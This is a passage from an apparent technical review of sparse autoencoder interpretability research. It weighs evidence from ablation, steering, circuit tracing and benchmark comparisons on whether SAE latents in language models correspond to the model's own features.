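| TopK with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The samples are small, but complexity rose considerably for both designs. One latent responded to health hazards such as fumes, injury and illness. Another was active only when the current token had appeared earlier in the text. Still, most of the about 25 latents listed from one tokenized SAE responded to short patterns, such as a number followed by "feet" or "meters", and only one matched the theme of a whole passage (film plots). Removing the current token therefore revealed the next most common local patterns more often than abstract concepts. Tokenized SAEs also tended to have more dead latents, from 10 to 50% in GPT-2.

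### A stricter definition of a token latent

The number of token latents depends heavily on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million latents from public SAEs on six models. For each latent, they took the 20 strongest activations and required three things:

- One word and its variants must account for at least 60% of the 20 tokens.
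- The strongest activation must exceed the second strongest by at least 30% of its own value.
- The main token must begin a word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

Only 364 of GPT-2's 294,912 latents (about 0.12%) met this definition. Cho and colleagues give 1.48% because they divide by the number of latents in one layer. Without the third requirement, the count rises to 4,227. The second requirement may exclude many more. As the formula is written, a latent equally active on every "told" fails because its two strongest activations are equal. The low count is therefore compatible with Dooms and Wilhelm's much higher estimates, which include any latent that mainly reconstructs a common token.

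In GPT-2, 91% of the single-token latents are at layer 0, before attention has brought in information from other positions. An SAE there has little to represent besides the current token and its position, so its token latents accurately describe the activations. Single-token latents at a late layer would need more explanation.

### Token entropy across layers

Token entropy measures, on a continuous scale, how specific a latent is to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues found that it rose with depth in trained Pythia models but not in the randomized ones, where it was also generally lower. If latents tracked only the current token, their entropy would stay low at every layer, so the rise is evidence that token identity alone does not explain the later latents of trained models.

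A latent with high entropy isn't necessarily abstract, because entropy was also consistently high in the noise control. The control's interpretability scores were near chance, so entropy is more useful alongside those scores than by itself.

A latent's entropy doesn't show whether patterns in the text are enough to explain it. Bricken and colleagues' latent for "the" in abstract algebra has an entropy close to zero because it responds mainly to one token. But the current token can't explain when the latent is active, since most occurrences of "the" are in other contexts. Conversely, a latent that is equally active on "make", "makes" and "making" has a higher entropy, but a simple spelling rule predicts its activity.

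### Latents that depend on context

Ordinary SAE training encourages this focus on the current position. The loss treats each activation separately, so shuffling the activations from a book would not change the total. *Priors in time* argues that standard SAE training therefore amounts to assuming that concepts at different positions are independent, whereas language model representations change systematically with context.

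Standard latents still carry some information from earlier text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares natural text with shuffled sequences that keep local continuity but break global continuity. It finds that latents' past activity tends to keep contributing along the same directions at later tokens. The current token's identity alone could not produce this persistence, although text that stays on one topic could.

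Temporal SAEs are designed to separate the two kinds of information. They divide the latents into a high-level and a low-level group, and train the high-level group to have similar activity on nearby tokens. According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which uses the method, training also makes the high-level group's activity differ between texts. Otherwise, latents with constant activity would satisfy the similarity requirement.

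*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 latents for the word "the" in one public Matryoshka SAE. The paper also tested its method on exam questions given to Pythia-160M. In plots, the high-level latents grouped tokens by subject and question, while the low-level latents, like those of Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, mainly reflected grammatical information. The activations therefore contained the question's subject, but the ordinary loss put less emphasis on it. This suggests that superficial latents partly reflect how researchers train SAEs, and don't mean that the model represents only superficial patterns.

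But the new objective also influences what the SAE finds. Exam questions have subjects whether or not a model uses them, so a loss that rewards steady activity will favour latents for subjects. Training temporal SAEs on transformers with random weights would show how much of the grouping depends on the model's training. Steady activity is also an imperfect sign of meaning. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead of on neighbouring tokens.

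Even latents for grammatical categories may depend on particular words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds a systematic link between latents and parts of speech, but the latents also respond to spelling and shared word stems. The problem is clearest for determiners. English has so few that separate latents for "the", "a" and "an" could cover most of the category without any latent representing determiners in general.

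*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes a test for whether a latent tracks a concept or only a surface pattern. A judge receives ten typical strong activations of the latent and looks for the best common explanation. The latent passes if one concept fits at least six of the examples and no single surface rule explains eight or more. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and local grammar. A latent for the word "told" would fail, while one for health hazards could pass.

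The check addresses a weakness of automated interpretability scores, which can be high for a correct description even if it only names a word. However, ten strong examples may not reveal a simpler rule that explains the weaker ones, and a latent that passes could still track a topic in the text that the model doesn't use.

### When a pattern in the text is also a feature

Defenders of SAEs can accept that latents reflect patterns in the input text and still regard them as features. Training a language model to predict text favors representing almost any correlation that makes prediction easier, and the model must also represent the tokens it receives. A latent for a common word or phrase may therefore match a direction that the model itself learned to use.

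Some evidence supports the reply for individual tokens. Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder directions pointed clearly towards one token's embedding. Removing these latents one at a time lowered the model's score for the matching token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE type and layer. So at least some token latents affect the output as their descriptions suggest.

A latent can also follow a superficial pattern that the model has to compute. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* identifies 114 latents in a model's final layer that promote or suppress large sets of words with the same first letter. The letter is that of the next token, which isn't yet in the text, so the current token's identity can't explain these latents. The paper suggests that the frequency of short phrases may still determine how finely they split, so the model's output and the statistics of the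 text could both shape these latents.

The reply is weaker when the SAE is trained on different text from the model, as in Heimersheim's Wikipedia example. Even with the same text, the model may have learned a frequent pattern as a combination of more general parts, as in the first version of the animal example.

It can also fail when information remains in the activations after the model has finished using it. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward unless a later layer removes it. A latent for "told" near the end of the network might therefore represent a direction that earlier layers used to interpret the sentence but that no remaining layer reads. The latent would describe the activation correctly and correspond to something the model had learned, but it would play no part in the remaining computation.

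Evidence about one SAE's token latents may not apply to another's. On the same base model, Cho and colleagues found that removing token latents from some SAEs caused a lasting drop in the token's rank among the model's predictions. When they removed latents from LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98% of cases. An accurate description of either kind of latent can name the same word, so the description can't show how much the model depends on the latent.

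## Whether the model's computation uses the latents

Researchers test whether the model depends on a latent by changing the latent's activity and looking at the output. In many of these experiments, the model's behaviour changes as the latent's description predicts. These results are the strongest case for treating latents as features of the model, because SAE training doesn't use the later layers that produce the change.

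### Ablation and steering

Ablation sets a latent's activity to zero. A latent with activity z and decoder direction d contributes z × d to the reconstruction, so ablating it amounts to subtracting that vector from the activation:

x′ = x − zd

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, whether or not the latent was active:

x′ = x + cd

Ablation tests whether the model needs the latent's contribution on a given text, and steering tests whether increasing that contribution is enough to produce a behaviour. The results can differ if two latents carry the same information, because ablating either one may change nothing even though steering with either produces the behaviour.

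### From single latents to circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, linked latents from different parts of a model into circuits, which are graphs of how latents influence one another and the output. They also asked people to pick out latents irrelevant to a classifier's task, and ablating these latents made the classifier generalise better.

Later circuit work often uses transcoders instead of SAEs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the difference: an SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder imitates what a feedforward layer does, taking the layer's input and predicting its output through sparse latents. A transcoder latent therefore stands for part of a computation. The direct influence of an earlier latent s on a later latent t is

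z × (e · Jd)

where z and d are the activity and decoder direction of s, e is the encoder vector of t, and J is a matrix that describes how the layers in between pass on a change. J comes from the model's own weights, with the attention patterns held fixed. The formula works for any d and e, however, so researchers could draw a connected graph for a poor dictionary too. The evidence comes from changing the latents in the graph and checking what happens.

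### Planning for a word that comes later

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports such a check on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the noun before it writes the article.

Hanna and Ameisen selected latents that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or had it in half of their ten strongest examples. Although they did not use the article to select latents, setting the selected latents to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong. Neither change had much effect with nouns that take "a", probably because the model chooses the more common article by default.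 Zeroing randomly chosen latents that were active at the same position occasionally did harm, but multiplying their activity did not help.

The "accountant" direction might resemble the direction that promotes "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other latents, which left only the direct effect on the output. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the latents hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other latents, such as those that promote articles.

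This is good evidence because the latents predicted an effect on a word that was not used to select them. But it supports a claim about groups of latents rather than individual ones, because the interventions changed all the planning latents for a prompt together. The Qwen models planned over longer distances less often. Anthropic researchers had found a latent for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku that shaped a whole line of verse ending in that word, but the Qwen models seldom planned their rhyming couplets this way.

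*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that sometimes correct themselves while researchers steer them. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. As a control, the researchers ablated three sets of 26 random latents that matched the originals in how often and how strongly they were active, and the rate was 4.2%. Matching matters because ablating a frequent, strong latent removes more of the activation. The latents seem to contribute to self-correction, but most of the behaviour remained without them.

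### What the weights predict

A latent's effect should also be visible in the model's weights, without running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token. The result shows which tokens the latent directly promotes. One latent in Gemma 2 9B promoted "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

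By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models promoted a coherent set of tokens, with more in the earliest and latest layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In Llama's early layers, the clearest matches were instead between encoder weights and the embeddings of input tokens, so latents there mostly recognise words in the input.

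Liu and Deng then ablated 100 of the coherent latents per layer, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they ablated a latent of matched norm that was active at the same position but promoted no coherent set of tokens. Ablating the coherent latent changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

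The weights therefore predict real effects, but the test is partly circular, because the team chose latents whose directions promoted certain tokens and then measured the scores of those same tokens. A direction made by averaging the unembedding vectors of "freezer" and "ice" would probably pass too, whether or not the model ever used it as a unit.

Liu and Deng's work on attention covers latents that need not have a clear meaning. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from others, which determines where it takes information from. Liu and Deng used the next layer's weights to find latents whose directions would focus a head's attention on a few other latents, or would attract attention themselves. Ablating the first group disturbed the predicted attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparison latents, and ablating the second by 9 to 37 times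 as much. These ratios may be inflated, because each selected latent was tested on the text that activated it most, while its comparison latent only had to be active on that text and have a decoder direction of similar length. Even so, some latents clearly affect which positions the next layer attends to, and a description of the text where they are active would miss this effect.

### Why an effect is not enough

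An output can respond to a direction without the model treating that direction as a unit. For a small change, the effect of steering on some output score is approximately

c × (g · d)

where g, the gradient, is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Any d that isn't perpendicular to g has some effect. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of 0.036 with g, so it needs about 28 times the strength of a perfectly aligned direction to change the score equally. A direction with a similarity of only 0.3 is already about eight times as effective as a random one. Blends of several features, like the greyhound latent in the earlier example, can easily do this well.

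Researchers therefore need several controls:

- Random directions that change the activation by the same amount show how much damage comes from the size of the change.
- Other latents with similar activity show whether the effect belongs to these latents or to active latents in general.
- Measurements on unrelated behaviour show whether the effect is specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes dividing the effect on the intended target by the effect on everything else, with a ratio near 1 indicating general damage.
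- Directions found with labelled data show whether the SAE's direction is better than, or even as good as, one that a researcher could obtain without a dictionary.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three nearly perpendicular latents from an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left performance on unrelated tasks intact. When they suppressed all three together, some recipes and instructions kept their layout but filled up with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+".

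| What they changed | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |

The random directions changed the activation's length and angle by about the same amount as the three latents. The team drew the other sets from latents that were active on the unrelated tasks and matched them to the original three in total length and in how nearly perpendicular they were. These comparisons make it unlikely that any large change to the activation would produce the codes, but the other changes damaged the output in other ways. Random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, and the other sets of latents produced broken text in 8 to 54% of cases, more than the original three did.

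The damage also doesn't fit the latents' labels, since a tomato soup recipe has no obvious connection to wonder or the philosophy of mind. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar mismatch in Gemma 2 2B for a latent labelled as an AI disclaimer with a comparison to humans. Steering against it lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected, but also raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text remained as varied as the model's normal output. The direction does affect what the model writes, but its label describes only part of that effect.

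Beating a random direction also doesn't single out one dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steers a model of astronomical data to restore a prediction that had failed. Steering vectors from all 15 of its dictionaries did better than a random vector of the same length, which recovered 13.4%, but changing only the seed moved the recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points. If dictionaries with such different effects all beat a random vector, that result can't show that any one of them contains the model's own units.

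### Comparison with supervised directions

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared SAEs with directions built from labels, using a task that researchers already understood well in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The model's circuit for this task depends on three attributes: the name that occurs once, the repeated name and the order in which the two first appear.

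For each value of an attribute, such as "the repeated name is John", the supervised direction is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. To change John to another name, the researchers subtracted the John direction and added the one for the new name. They judged each edit by whether the model then gave the same answer as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the new value. Swapping one supervised direction for another gave the same answer at least 80% of the time.

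SAEs were less precise. An algorithm chose which latents to remove and add, ignoring their descriptions. In SAEs trained only on prompts for this task, changing two to six latents could change the order of the names. Edits to the name that occurs once had a small effect. In SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often took 32 or more changes, and the edits sometimes removed almost the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their SAEs exhaustively, and better ones might narrow the gap.

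Many individual latents matched attributes of the task. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the clearly interpretable latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. So these latents carried information the model used, even where they didn't separate it into its parts.

SAE training can miss information that the model relies on. In one case, an attention head stores two names in the same activation, one that occurs once and one that is repeated, and removing either has a similar effect on the answer. The SAEs repeatedly learned latents for the name that occurs once but hardly any for the repeated name, whose supervised directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the other name's directions in the activations, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. The dictionary's contents therefore depended on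 the size of the directions, even though the model relied on both names.

A larger comparison gives a similar result. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In one task, the variable is the carried digit in an addition. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25, where the units produce a carry, and on 30 + 47, where they don't. They copy the supposed carry from the second run into the first. If the method has located the carry correctly, the model should answer 32 instead of 42 for 17 + 25.

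The benchmark gives neurons, principal components and SAE latents the same help: a mask, trained on labelled examples, selects which of them to copy. (Neurons here are the plain coordinates of the activation.) A supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS) is free to learn its own directions. The scores for Gemma 2 are percentages of edits with the expected result, averaged over layers:

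| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried digit | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

SAE latents were no better than neurons for any of these variables, and were often worse. This counts against the idea that latents are the natural units for these computations. Some latents could still be natural units, because people chose the variables and the model may divide the problem differently. No method found the carried digit in Gemma, perhaps because the model doesn't compute one.

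DAS trains its directions to produce the expected change, so a high score also shows only that a direction controls the output, which is a weaker claim than that the direction is a unit of the model. Some variables may not correspond to directions at all. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a follow-up competition.

### Latents that track a variable but have no effect

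The opposite result, a latent with a clear meaning but no effect, is more direct evidence against the claim that latents are features. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked for such latents in small transformers trained on artificial languages, where the grammar determines what the model must track. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so the model has to track how many more expressions are needed to complete a sequence.

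The researchers found a latent that was active when exactly one more expression was needed. If the model used it as a counter, fixing it at a high value should make the model finish after one expression. They fixed it at its largest value, zero and the negative of its largest value. In their four examples, the model still produced the 4, 1, 2 or 8 expressions that the sequence required. In a language that imitates simple English, changing a latent for adjectives had almost no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or the grammar.

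These latents tracked real variables, and the models must have kept some form of count to complete the sequences. The experiments show that the models didn't depend on these latents in the expected way, but the directions weren't necessarily useless, because other latents may have carried the same information. In Qwen3, suppressing one of three latents left recipes intact, but suppressing all three disrupted them. Testing groups of latents in the artificial languages would help determine whether the latents there were redundant or irrelevant.

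A null result can also come from a mistake in the method. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a toy model in which the learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature. Positive steering along the learned direction pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Menon and colleagues avoided this error by testing both signs.

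They then added a term to the SAE's loss to make the latents' effects more predictable. It mixes the latents of two similar tokens and penalises any difference between the output this produces and the same mixture of the two original outputs. With this term, the adjective latent made nouns more likely to follow, as the grammar requires, although strong changes to the latent soon made the sentences ungrammatical. They found latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this language, what may follow those words doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so their effect on the output is simple. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their loss favours such cases.

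One non-language model relied on some SAE latents but very little on others that were clearly interpretable. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) matched latents by their physical role across SAEs with different seeds and tested whether removing them affected the model's estimate of a neutrino's direction. Removing several clearly interpretable latents changed the error by at most 0.05 degrees, while removing latents associated with brightness changed it by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees in every seed. Raising and lowering the brightness latents both made the estimate worse, so the model wasn't using them as a simple scale from dim to bright.

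In language models, the strength of a latent's correlation with a task can be a very poor guide to the effect of steering along its direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selects the latents with the largest statistical coefficients for a task and steers along their directions by a small amount. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. The two had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, and 50% is the rate expected by chance.

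### Poor results on practical tasks

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen relate their findings to two other negative results about the usefulness of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no downstream advantage for SAEs in sparse probing, and simple baselines beat SAEs at steering on the AxBench benchmark. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported that probes built on SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

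These findings are only indirect evidence about whether latents are the model's features. A linear probe can use any information in the activation, including information that the model ignores, so it may outperform the SAEs without finding a feature. Its success shows only that the information was available along some direction. If the model has a single feature for harmful intent, the SAEs apparently didn't isolate it well, which is evidence that their dictionaries are incomplete. But a faithful dictionary would also do badly if the model has no such feature. Either way, we can't tell from the result whether the SAE's other latents match directions that the model uses.

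The steering results have a similar limit, because a simple baseline can combine everything that separates two sets of texts, while a latent may correspond to only one part of the difference. A latent that performs worse than the baseline is a worse tool for steering, but it may still be a small part of the mechanism the model uses.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE can fail to reconstruct a large part of an activation. If it explains 85% of the variance, the typical length of its error is √0.15, or about 39%, of the activation's typical distance from the mean. The model's later layers normally receive this missing part too and may depend on it, which would help explain why GPT-4 did much worse on an SAE's reconstructions.

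In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that linear functions of the activation could predict about half of this remainder, the error vector, and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did. So the error isn't random noise. The predictable half may contain features that the SAE hasn't learned. The other half seems to contain fewer of them, so it is doubtful that a larger dictionary would account for all of the error. This is strong evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the latents they do contain are features.

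The error also limits what circuits can explain. Hanna and Ameisen add each transcoder's error to their graphs as a separate node, so that the graph reproduces the model's output on the given prompt. These error nodes can influence later latents, but they have no description. If a large share of the influence on an answer passes through them, the described latents explain only the rest. An ablation may also fail because information that the researcher removed from a latent remains in the error.

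### What researchers call latents in 2026

Papers in 2026 still use the word "feature" for different parts of an SAE. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses it for every decoder direction and adds that each can be interpreted as a concept. Liu and Deng use it for the pair of encoder weights and decoder direction, because reading from the activation and writing to it are different operations. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses the term "latent features" and claims, more cautiously, that sparse directions can sometimes be used for control.

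Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen works at Anthropic) go further and write that the models themselves have planning features. They have causal evidence for the latents they call planning features.
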